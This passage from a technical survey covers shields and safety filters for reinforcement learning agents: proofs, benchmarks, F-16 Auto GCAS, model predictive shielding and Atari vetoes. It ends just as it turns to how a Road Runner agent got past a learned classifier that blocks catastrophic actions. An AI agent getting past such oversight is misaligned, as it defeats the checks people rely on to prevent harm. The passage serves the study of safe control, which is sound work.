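- If a policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered MDP, then the policy and shield together come within ε of the best safe policy in the original environment.

The last part follows from comparing two equations. The value of the best safe policy satisfies

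V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s') ]

In the filtered MDP, the best value satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · expected V(s') ]

The second equation allows more proposals, but φ maps every proposal to a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so both equations take the maximum over the same executed actions. Since γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, they have the same single bounded solution, and the two values are equal.

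This argument holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one. If projection and a failsafe controller permit the same set of actions, the best achievable reward is the same for both. The differences between them in the pendulum and quadrotor benchmark must therefore come from how well the agents learned in the time available.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- A safe set exists, and every training episode starts inside it.
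- The environment, the rewards and the shield do not change over time.
- Rewards are bounded, and later rewards count for less.
- The shield is perfect.
- The algorithm's own conditions for convergence, such as sufficient exploration, also hold under the shield.

The second assumption rules out shields that designers extend or repair during training. It also requires the agent to observe the shield's state if the shield has a memory, as with the water tank's three-second rule. The theorem concerns the policy and shield together, so it does not show that the policy is safe without the shield. An optimal policy in the filtered MDP may propose unsafe actions at every step.

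### When the shield is too restrictive

Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive shield can limit the agent's performance, but they do not calculate how much reward the agent would lose. If the shield keeps the system inside a smaller safe set, then by the same argument the agent can at best match the best policy the shield permits. That policy can fall short of the best safe policy by any amount.

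Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can reach the goal in 5 steps through a narrow but safe passage, so the reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 at the start. A shield that blocks the passage might force the robot to take a 15-step detour, which lowers the value to 2.1. If there is no detour, the value is 0. In either case, more training cannot recover the lost value.

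### The driving experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. They used its car, which has two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it received more reward for driving fast and close to a circle inside the wall, and was not allowed to cross the wall.

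The car has too many sensor readings (72 in Goal and 40 in Circle) for a computer to calculate the safe set on a grid. Instead, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the safety value V from the previous section, along with a fallback policy that tries to avoid danger. They built two shields from these:

- The value-based shield relies on the network's estimate of whether the system is safe.
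- The rollout-based shield simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It permits the action if the simulated car almost comes to a stop without a violation, because a stationary car is safe.

They trained agents with SAC under each shield, with five random seeds per method. For comparison, they also trained an unshielded SAC agent whose episodes ended after any violation, and an agent with CPO, a constrained-learning method. Training lasted 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

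| | Violations during training | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based shield | None | About the same as unshielded SAC | Highest |
| Value-based shield | Some, but fewer than without a shield | About the same as unshielded SAC | Similar to unshielded SAC |
| Unshielded SAC | Second most in Goal, most in Circle | Similar to the shielded agents | Below the rollout-based shield |
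| CPO | Most in Goal, second most in Circle | Much lower | Very low |

Oh and colleagues plot the returns as learning curves rather than listing them as numbers. When they trained CPO for longer, it caught up with the other methods in Goal. In Circle, it matched unshielded SAC but stayed below the agent with the rollout-based shield.

That agent also learned much faster than the others in Circle. The researchers suggest that driving fast near the wall makes collisions likely, so the shield saved the agent many unproductive attempts. In Goal, the shortest route often avoided the obstacles anyway, and the shield made less difference.

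These results fit the theorem but test it only loosely, because neither shield was proven to be perfect. The theorem also doesn't predict the shielded agent's higher return in Circle. The unshielded agent could have driven exactly like the shielded one and earned the same reward, so its lower return shows that it had not found the best policy.

The violation counts cover only the training of the driving policy. Before that, the researchers trained the fallback policy in simulation for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as they used for the driving policy. A designer without a simulator could not build the shield this way.

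### Why the learner can get stuck

The theorem guarantees that a best policy exists under the shield, but an agent with limited training may not find it. Markgraf and colleagues analyse one reason, which they call action aliasing, where projection turns many proposed actions into the same executed action.

The problem appears in actor-critic algorithms, which train two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q(s, a). For an actor that outputs a single action π(s), each update changes the actor's parameters θ in proportion to

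(∂π/∂θ) · (∂Q/∂a)

The second factor is the slope of the critic, which shows whether a slightly higher or lower action would be better. For the cart, every proposal from −0.94 to +2 leads to an executed action of −0.94, so a perfect critic assigns them all the same value and its slope there is zero.

Suppose the best safe acceleration is −1.5 and the actor currently proposes +1. The critic's estimates do not move the actor away from +1. An agent that explores widely enough will eventually try −1.5 and learn that it is better, but one that only tries actions close to +1 will not.

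When the agent has several controls, the slope disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the set of safe actions, so the agent can still learn to move along the edge. At a corner, the slope disappears in more directions.

The learning signal is also lost, but at a different point, if the projection is the actor's last layer. The critic then evaluates only safe actions and has a useful slope, but the update also has to pass through the projection. The projection's output doesn't change when the proposal moves from +1 to +0.9, so the update is again zero.

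Markgraf and colleagues illustrated both cases using a single state of their quadrotor. They trained a critic on random actions and then updated an actor 50 times. Without a shield, the actor reached the best action, which was safe. With the projection in the environment, the actor kept proposing unsafe actions, and the projected versions of those actions were not the best either. With the projection in the actor, it also failed to reach the best action.

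This difference helps to explain why the environment version usually did better with TD3. A real critic's errors can leave some slope where a perfect critic would have none. The projection's slope there is exactly zero, however, and several runs with the projection in the actor failed to converge.

The squared-distance penalty from the previous section restores the missing slope. At a proposal of +1, its slope is 2 × (1 + 0.94) = 3.88, which pushes the actor back towards the safe range. A constant penalty leaves the critic flat except for a step at the edge of that range.

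If the projection is part of the actor, a penalty in the reward cannot fix the zero gradient. Markgraf and colleagues compared two additions to the actor's objective. The first is the squared distance between the proposed action and its projection at the current step, which pulls proposals only to the edge of the safe actions. The second is another critic that estimates all future penalties and can pull proposals into the interior. With TD3, the added critic worked better on the pendulum, quadrotor and heating tasks, while the squared distance worked better in navigation, where the best actions usually lie on the edge.

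### Blending the two actions

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid the sudden switch between the agent's action and a safe one. Their method, AutoSafe, executes a mixture of the two:

executed action = (1 − λ) · proposed action + λ · safe action

The safe action comes from a backup controller, and λ depends on the remaining safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its boundary:

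λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

λ is therefore 0 at a full margin and 1 at the boundary, where the backup controller takes over completely. The parameter p determines how late the blending begins. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.27 if p is 2, but only 0.05 if p is 6. The agent learns p together with its policy.

If the proposal changes by 1, the executed action changes by 1 − λ, so the agent can learn from its proposals until it reaches the boundary. Blending also scales the random variation in the agent's actions by 1 − λ, so it explores less as the danger increases.

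The drawback is that AutoSafe also changes actions that are already safe. Suppose an agent can accelerate between −2 and +2, the safe action is −2 and λ is 0.27. The agent can then accelerate at no more than 0.92, even if +2 would be safe. AutoSafe is therefore not a perfect shield, and the filtered-MDP theorem does not guarantee that its best policy matches the best safe one.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a cart-pole, controlling blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a goal and guiding a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The table shows average returns over five seeds, followed by the number of safety violations.

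| Task | SAC, no shield | Switch to backup controller | Barrier-function projection | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 479; 74 | 385; 0 | 448; 44 | 478; 0 |
| Glucose | −155; 24 | −124; 0 | −143; 13 | −131; 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.6; 2,437 | 17.5; 50 | 132; 877 | 741; 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 602; 1,896 | 1,881; 0.2 | 13; 17,502 | 2,015; 0 |

AutoSafe had no violations in any task, and its advantage was largest for the quadrotor. Cao and colleagues attribute the other shields' poor results on the two harder tasks to frequent, abrupt interventions. The table only partly supports this explanation. On the four-legged robot, the return from switching to the backup controller was only 135 lower than AutoSafe's, a small difference compared with AutoSafe's standard deviation of 758. The barrier-function shield allowed thousands of violations, so its low returns may result from a poor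 barrier as much as from overriding.

A more controlled experiment used the cart-pole. The backup controller always steered the cart towards the centre, while the agent's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. With hard switching and a target of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, interventions became less frequent at first but stopped declining after about 20,000 steps. The critic's error rose sharply at the same time, and learning stalled. With AutoSafe, the agent relied less and less on the backup controller at all three distances.

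The backup controller in this experiment took over whenever the cart-pole came too close to the boundary, even if the agent's action was safe, so hard switching was also not perfect in the theorem's sense. Part of the lost performance may therefore come from the shield blocking safe actions, which longer training would not fix.

Cao and colleagues also used AutoSafe to train a real cart-pole in three runs, at 50 control steps a second. The cart-pole operated safely while its performance improved. The method requires a backup controller and a model good enough to certify that controller. Cao and colleagues note that an inaccurate or overly cautious model can limit what the agent learns.

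### Infinite training and practice

The filtered-MDP theorem guarantees that an agent reaches the best reward it can, but only if the algorithm converges. Markgraf and colleagues' proof that both positions of the projection have the same optimal value also does not take training time into account. Langlois and Everitt's results on which algorithms ignore overrides apply in the limit of infinite training and assume a separate stored value for every state and action. Most of the agents in these experiments used neural networks and trained for a limited number of steps, so none of these proofs guarantees that they would find the best policy.

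The stalled cart-pole and the faster learning in the Circle task are therefore both consistent with the theorem. How much a shield helps or hinders learning within a given amount of training is an empirical question, and results so far vary with the task, the algorithm and even the random seed. The same is true of the effect of removing the shield. A penalty makes an agent less likely to depend on the shield, but in two-dimensional docking more than half of the test runs without it still failed.

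## Aircraft ground-collision avoidance: overriding with a backup manoeuvre

The US Air Force has had an action-override system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on the F-16 fighter since 2014. Shortly before the aircraft would hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes over from the human pilot, flies a fixed recovery manoeuvre and gives control back.

The system is meant to prevent crashes in which the aircraft works properly. A pilot may pass out in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. By 2006, warnings and better training had produced no statistically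 significant change in the rate of these crashes among US fighters over the previous 40 years.

### Predicting the recovery

Auto GCAS contains no model of the pilot. It repeatedly computes what would happen if the recovery began now. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes the calculation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The software reads the aircraft's position and motion, along with its mass, configuration and available thrust.
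2. It predicts the path of a recovery: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. At low speed, where the wings cannot produce 5 g, it assumes a gentler pull.
3. It scans a stored terrain map in a fan ahead of the aircraft. The map is a grid of heights about 90 metres apart.
4. It divides the fan into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band. This reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile.
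5. It compares the predicted path with the profile, adding a safety buffer to the terrain.

As soon as the path touches the profile, the autopilot flies the recovery, according to Thuloweit in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. It keeps pulling up until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. The system then returns control to the pilot, as Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery*.

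Both accounts describe a student pilot who passed out during a turn of more than 8 g in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 3 miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor called "recover" over the radio. The aircraft rolled upright and began to climb. The student woke up, saw the ground and pulled up as well.

The pilot can still control the aircraft during an override. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that the student's pull added to the recovery and that pilots can override the system. Two pilots who lost consciousness in 2020 came round during the pull-up and helped, the Air Force Safety Center said in Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other.

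### Why it waits until the last moment

The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, prevent collisions. The shields for the water tank and the pendulum reverse this priority by blocking any action they cannot verify as safe. Auto GCAS manoeuvres only if there is reasonable certainty that doing so will not make things worse, and it checks its own data and components for faults. In doubtful cases the pilot keeps control, so the system does not guarantee that the aircraft will never hit the ground.

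The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, so an override that interferes too often may not be running when somebody needs it. The US Navy had learned this from an early ground-warning system, which gave so many false alarms that pilots began disabling it before take-off.

In 1997, test pilots flew towards terrain to find out how early a recovery could start without seeming premature. They started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, then rated their anxiety. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the point where a pilot would no longer find a recovery premature and the last point at which a recovery would still clear the ground. The tests put this at 1.5 seconds for the F-16.

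The researchers measured the margin in time because the equivalent distance varies so much. At a constant 240 m/s, an ideal 5-g pull-up from a 30-degree dive uses about 190 metres of height, and staying in the dive for another 1.5 seconds uses 180. In a 60-degree dive, the pull-up uses about 690 metres and the extra 1.5 seconds about 310. To leave a 1.5-second margin, the pull-up would therefore have to start 370 metres above flat ground in the first dive and 1,000 metres in the second, not counting the time needed to roll upright.

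The software builds its terrain profile from only the highest point at each distance, so a canyon wall beside the aircraft can look like an obstacle in front of it. In early tests, this stopped pilots from flying as low as they wanted. The engineers added a check that narrows the scan when a pilot is deliberately flying low. The narrower scan reduces unwanted recoveries in canyons but also provides less protection.

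Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about the system. The pilots trusted it most of all because it avoided false alarms. It also helped that the recovery was one they would have flown themselves, and that two arrows on the head-up display moved towards each other as an activation approached. The researchers warn that these arrows, or too much faith in the system, could tempt pilots to fly closer to the ground than before.

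### Saves and unwanted activations

On an undated page, AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 ground collisions. That figure is the developers' estimate from 48 test flights covering nine categories of past accidents, not a success rate in service.

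Less is public about unwanted activations. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights "without a single failure". The programme's last flight crossed Sierra Nevada canyons at low level to look for unwarranted recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions later changes to the predictions, recoveries and height buffers, partly to reduce unwanted activations. Thuloweit adds that the test squadron checks fixes for problems found in the field. None of these official accounts gives a rate of unwanted activations in service.

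The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. The US Navy once dropped a plan to automate the warning system on its F/A-18s because it could not justify the cost of verifying software that takes control from a pilot. The Navy will now begin installing Auto GCAS on two versions of that aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### The Simplex architecture

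Auto GCAS is an instance of a general design that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) and that engineers call the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify
- a backup controller, which is simple enough to trust and only has to keep the system safe
- a switching rule, which hands control to the backup while the backup can still succeed

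On the F-16, the untrusted controller is the pilot, the backup is the recovery manoeuvre, and the switching rule is the comparison with the terrain profile. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the switching rule. The untrusted controller can be a person, a neural network or faulty software, and it can change while the other two stay the same.

A 1995 incident showed this independence. An experimental F-16 with an early version of Auto GCAS was testing an automated bombing system, which was conventional software. An undetected failure made that system start a 5-g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet, when the aircraft was banked past the vertical and flying at about 460 knots, and levelled it out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after the automatic recovery began. The engineers later calculated that starting the recovery after that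 half-second delay would have used another 475 feet, taking the aircraft 185 feet below the ground.

### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The method needs a model of how the system moves, a backup controller, and a safe region in which the backup can keep the system forever. For a car, this region could be the states in which it is stopped away from traffic.

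When the agent proposes action a in state s, the shield simulates that one action and then the backup:

s₁ = f(s, a), and from then on s_{k+1} = f(s_k, b(s_k))

The shield permits action a if the simulated run reaches the permanently safe region within N steps of following the backup and breaks no rule on the way. Otherwise, it executes the backup's action for the current state.

Call a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, safely reaches the region within N steps. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. There are two cases at each step:

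- If the shield permits the agent's action, the next state is recoverable, because the shield has just checked exactly that.
- If the shield rejects the action, it executes the backup. The current state is recoverable, so the next one lies on a path that the shield already knows to be safe, or the system is already in the region and the backup keeps it there.

The system is therefore in a recoverable state at every step, and no recoverable state breaks a rule. This is the same induction as before, with the recoverable states as the safe set. Nobody has to compute this set in advance, because the shield tests one state at a time by simulation. It therefore avoids the grids that limit Hamilton-Jacobi methods to a few variables. The rollout-based shield that Oh and colleagues tested on a simulated car works on the same principle.

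The simulation has to finish before the next action is due. It runs the backup for at most N steps, so its computing time is easy to bound. By contrast, Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that builds a small MDP of the next few steps while the agent runs, with no limit on the worst-case computing time. That shield suits agents that can stop and wait for the result, which an aircraft cannot do.

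The shield needs the final region as well as the simulation, because checking only for violations in the next N steps could permit an action that makes a crash inevitable at step N + 1. The induction also assumes that the real system behaves as the model predicts. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, also from 2019, extends the method to systems with random disturbances.

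### What a weak backup costs

The recoverable states depend on the backup. If it is weak, the shield will reject actions that a better backup would have made safe.

The cart from the pendulum and quadrotor section is 5 m from a wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s. If the backup manoeuvre is full braking at 2 m/s², the cart can stop 1 m short of the wall.

Now suppose the designers choose a gentle backup that brakes at only 1 m/s². The cart would then need 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, so its state is not recoverable. At 5 m from the wall, the highest recoverable speed is about 3.2 m/s with the gentle backup and about 4.5 m/s with full braking, even though the cart's brakes are the same.

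A short horizon has a similar effect. If N is 2 and each step lasts half a second, full braking can stop the cart only if it is moving at 2 m/s or less. The shield would then reject any action that left the cart moving faster than that, even with the wall 100 m away.

Engineers faced the same problem when they considered Auto GCAS for transport and tanker aircraft. A fighter can pull up over almost any obstacle, but a heavy aircraft climbs so poorly that a system with only a pull-up as backup might have to intervene miles before a mountain that the crew could easily fly around. A turn to the side would let the system wait much longer.

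Adding backup manoeuvres also helps, because only one has to work. The Navy's later warning system predicts two recoveries, a wings-level pull-up and a pull-up at the current bank angle, and warns the pilot only when both would hit the ground. In 2012, NASA tested a version of Auto GCAS for small drones that ran on a smartphone aboard the drone and chose among three escape manoeuvres. But each extra backup adds a path to simulate at every step and a manoeuvre to verify.

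### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan at every step instead of relying on a fixed controller. Wabersich and Zeilinger developed this approach in *Linear Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-Based Control* (2018) and later papers. In its basic form, the filter takes the agent's proposed action a and solves

minimise ‖u₀ − a‖² over u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

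subject to three conditions: the states follow the model from the current state, every state and action on the way is allowed, and the last state lies in a permanently safe region. The filter executes u₀ and discards the rest of the plan unless it needs it later. If some safe plan begins with a, then u₀ = a and the agent gets its way. Otherwise, the filter executes the nearest action with which a safe plan can begin.

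The guarantee comes from the previous plan. After the system executes u₀, the remaining actions u₁ to u_{N−1} still lead to the permanently safe region, and one more action keeps the system there. Together, these actions form a valid plan of the same length, so the optimisation problem also has a solution at the next step. If the solver runs out of time, the system can follow the old plan. As with the other methods, this holds only if the model is accurate or the designers allow for its errors.

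The filter can be much more permissive than a single fixed backup. For the heavy aircraft, it could plan a climb, a left turn or a right turn, whichever disturbs the crew's course least. But it must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can be hard if the motion is nonlinear or the safe space has gaps. Bastani's shield only runs a simulation, and it can use any recovery policy, including one trained by reinforcement learning. The filter is also a form of projection, so it too tends to leave the system at the edge of what is safe.

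### Recovery with the task in mind

Neither a fixed backup nor a predictive filter accounts for the agent's goal. Suppose a robot's goal is behind an obstacle and the agent proposes driving straight ahead. The backup brakes, the agent proposes the same action at the next step, and the robot stays still or moves forward in jerks. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies of this "chattering", in which a policy trained without regard to the filter keeps triggering overrides.

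Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed response with a planner. When the agent's action fails the check, the planner looks for a safe recovery that also makes progress, such as steering round the obstacle. It adds up the rewards over a short horizon and uses the agent's own neural network to estimate what would follow:

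r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(N−1)·r_{N−1} + γ^N · (estimated value of the last state)

The network's estimate can be wrong, especially early in training, but the factor γ^N reduces the effect of any error. With γ = 0.9, an error shrinks to 35 per cent of its size after 10 steps and 12 per cent after 20. Errors can reduce reward but not safety, because safety does not depend on the estimate.

The agent also learns from the planner's recoveries, which give it examples of actions that are both safe and useful. With a fixed backup, it would learn only that braking followed its proposal. Banerjee and colleagues report that the learned policies came to perform well and be safe in practice. However, the shield must solve a planning problem whenever it intervenes, in addition to running its check at every step.

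### Learned controllers in flight

In April 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA announced that machine-learning agents had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

Here, the final safeguard against the software was a person who could switch it off. Nobody used the switch, so there is little evidence of how well the handover would have worked. Even an alert pilot can be too late, as in the 1995 incident, when a test pilot at 420 feet was late by half a second. Close to the ground, a learned controller therefore needs an automatic backup as well.

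The record of Auto GCAS with pilots does not show how often such a backup would have to act for a learned policy. The nuisance budget works because conscious pilots almost always pull up in time on their own. A learned policy may not, particularly if it trained behind a shield and came to depend on it, as many of the spacecraft-docking agents did. The backup would then have to fly the recovery far more often than it does for pilots, each time with little more than a second to spare.

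## Atari games: blocking by look-ahead and by learned human vetoes

Most of the shields so far rely on a hand-written model, such as the water tank's automaton or the cart's equations. Most Atari games have no such model. The 2017 shield for Seaquest covered only when the submarine must and must not surface. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, but these can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations of values, far too many to list.

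Researchers have tried two substitutes for a written model. The first is the emulator, the program that imitates the console, which a shield can use to simulate possible futures before the agent acts. The second is a person who watches the agent and vetoes catastrophic actions until a classifier has learned to veto them instead.

### Searching ahead in the emulator

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, built a shield that needs only the emulator and a test that labels each state as safe or unsafe. It looks H steps ahead, a number they call the prescience bound. As the full version of the paper describes it, the shield works roughly like this at every step:

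1. It plays out the next H steps in the emulator, assuming that the agent follows its own policy. If no unsafe state turns up, the agent's action goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, it rolls the emulator back and tries other sequences of actions.
3. It executes the action the agent likes best among those that begin at least one safe sequence of H steps.
4. If no action begins a safe sequence, the agent's original choice goes ahead.

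One safe sequence is enough because the games themselves are deterministic, so the same actions from the same state always have the same result. In the experiments, only the start varied, with the agent taking over after one of 30 waiting times. Researchers often add more randomness, such as a 25 per cent chance in every frame that the emulator repeats the previous action. The shield would then have to consider every possible outcome of each action, as the drone's shield does with the wind.

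The search can take a lot of computation. The console accepts 18 inputs, so looking H steps ahead can mean trying up to 18^H sequences, which is about 1.9 million for H = 5 and 3.6 trillion for H = 10. The search usually finishes much sooner, because unsafe states are fairly rare and the agent's own plan often passes. The shield also stores unsafe sequences from earlier steps.

### 42 properties in 31 games

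To test agents, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games. (The full version counts 43.) Their software checks these properties using the number of lives, the score and the pixels on the screen. A chart in the paper sorts the properties into three groups:

- Four are "minimal", which means that even an agent acting at random satisfies them more than half the time.
- Four are "shallow", which means that the agent could always have prevented a violation within the last 10 frames.
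- The other 34 are difficult. Many of them forbid losing a life.

In Assault, for example, the player loses a life if the gun overheats from firing too often. The player can always prevent this by holding fire just before the gun overheats, so the property is shallow.

The researchers tested six trained agents that used some of the best algorithms of the time, including DQN, A3C, IQN and Rainbow. Every agent violated 24 of the 42 properties, including the overheating rule, and only the four minimal properties held for all six agents. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69 in the full version, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50 per cent.

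With the shield, all six agents satisfied all four shallow properties, and looking three steps ahead was enough for the simple ones. The shield also eliminated the remaining violations of some difficult properties that an agent had already satisfied from most starting points. But every agent still violated 22 of the 34 difficult properties. Shielded agents scored only slightly higher on average, and Giacobbe and colleagues suggest this is one reason training for reward had not removed the violations.

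### A danger just beyond the search depth

A search that looks only a limited number of steps ahead misses any danger that becomes unavoidable before it comes within that range. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates this with a robot beside a conveyor belt that leads to a pool of acid.

Suppose the belt has three cells and carries the robot one cell further at each step, whatever the robot does. The shield looks three steps ahead.

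- The robot is beside the belt and proposes to step onto it. Over the next three steps it would be on the first, second and third cells. None of them contains acid, so the shield permits the action.
- The robot is now on the first cell. Every sequence of actions ends in the acid at the third step. No action passes the test, so the agent's own choice goes ahead, and the robot falls in.

Looking four steps ahead would have prevented this, but a four-step shield would still fail on a belt with four cells. The Atari shield neither computes the safe set backward nor requires, as Bastani does, that each simulated run end in a permanently safe region. Either method would prevent the failure on a belt of any length.

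The shield therefore guarantees only that it will execute an action that begins a safe sequence of H steps whenever one exists. Such an action may not exist at the next step, so the inductive safety argument used for other shields fails here. Within those H steps, however, the prediction is exact, because the shield looks ahead using the emulator, which is the environment itself.

Some violations happen too long after the action that causes them for look-ahead to detect. In Bowling, a ball that misses every pin passes them hundreds of frames after the player throws it, and searching even 100 steps ahead would mean checking up to 10¹²⁵ action sequences. To try to account for danger beyond the search, Goodall and Belardinelli later replaced the emulator with a learned model and added a neural network that estimates the danger after the last simulated step. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q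 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still searches a fixed number of steps, using either a simulator or a learned model, but also compares the rewards of the alternatives when the agent's action fails the check.

### Computing the shield between decisions

Even a short search can take longer than the agent can wait. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that starts computing before the agent has to choose. For example, a service robot in a corridor cannot choose a new direction until it reaches the end, so the shield can use the time until then to work out which directions will be safe.

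Unlike the Atari shield, this one needs a written model. Designers must supply a map and the probability that each other robot takes each route at a junction, which they can estimate from observations. The shield never analyses the whole model, though. It works only on the part that matters for the next decision:

1. When the agent enters a corridor, the shield builds a small MDP from everyone's current position.
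2. Until the agent reaches the junction, only the others make choices, so the MDP branches over their possible routes.
3. After the junction, the MDP covers h more steps for everyone.
4. For each corridor the agent could take next, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision.
5. It blocks the corridors that are too risky, using the same relative test as a δ-shield.

If another robot chooses its route while the agent is still in the corridor, the shield can repeat the computation with less uncertainty. The repeat is quick because the shield can reuse most of the earlier results and change only the starting state.

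The researchers tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first or make the other crash. They timed 200 computations for each setting. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average was more than 10 seconds. An earlier shield that Jansen and colleagues computed in advance for a similar game took about six hours with a horizon of only 10, though the comparison is rough because the games differed.

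With a horizon of 15, the shielded snake never lost to a collision during training. Afterwards, with the shield still in place, it won 96 of 100 games, while a snake trained and tested without a shield won 54.

That comparison does not show what the agent itself had learned. In an extended version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the researchers trained deep Q-learning agents and tested each with and without the shield. Some received a penalty of 100 for each action the shield blocked, including actions they had not proposed. The table shows wins in 1,000 games for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks. The thresholds are the highest collision risk the shield allowed during training; in testing, the threshold was always 0.01.

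| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and penalty, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield and penalty, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

When tested without the shield, the agent that had trained without one did best. The penalty helped the others, but they still did worse. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early, for actions that might lead to a crash several moves later, and that this may have kept the agent from learning what the actual danger was. With the shield, all four agents did about equally well and lost only when the opponent finished its apples first. As in the spacecraft docking experiments, designers who train an agent with a shield should plan to keep using it after training.

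This method would not help much in an Atari game, where the agent acts every few frames. The researchers say it probably becomes impractical if every state requires a decision, because there is almost no time between decisions and the small MDPs become large. Shields that start from a complete stored model, such as the online shields of Heck and colleagues, can respond within a few milliseconds.

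### A person with a veto

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used human judgement in place of a model. Their procedure has three phases:

1. **Human oversight.** A new agent plays a slowed-down game while a person watches every action it proposes. If an action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty. The software records each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
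2. **Classifier training.** The game pauses while a neural network, which the researchers call the Blocker, learns from these records to predict what the person would block.
3. **Automatic oversight.** The Blocker takes over from the person, and the game runs at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker scores each action and blocks any that scores above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless veto, so the researchers recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

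The Blocker also has to replace each action it blocks, and the researchers chose a simple rule for each game. In Pong, the Blocker always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the action with the lowest danger score was always available.

Events in an Atari game cause no real harm, so the researchers chose which ones to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means keeping away from the Coyote. All three catastrophes can be avoided at the last moment, much like violations of the shallow properties of Giacobbe and colleagues, so the human overseer did not need to be good at the game.

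Two of the researchers watched the agents play for about four and a half hours per game. In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophes occurred while the person or the Blocker oversaw the agents, and the agents still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still left one death every 10,000 frames.

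The researchers also trained agents with a large penalty for catastrophes but no Blocker to prevent them. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the network kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers froze the network and made it always choose its preferred action, the agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs the Blocker permanently.

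### How Road Runner's agent got past the classifier

The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not seen in training, including one the researchers had rewarded for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker failed badly.

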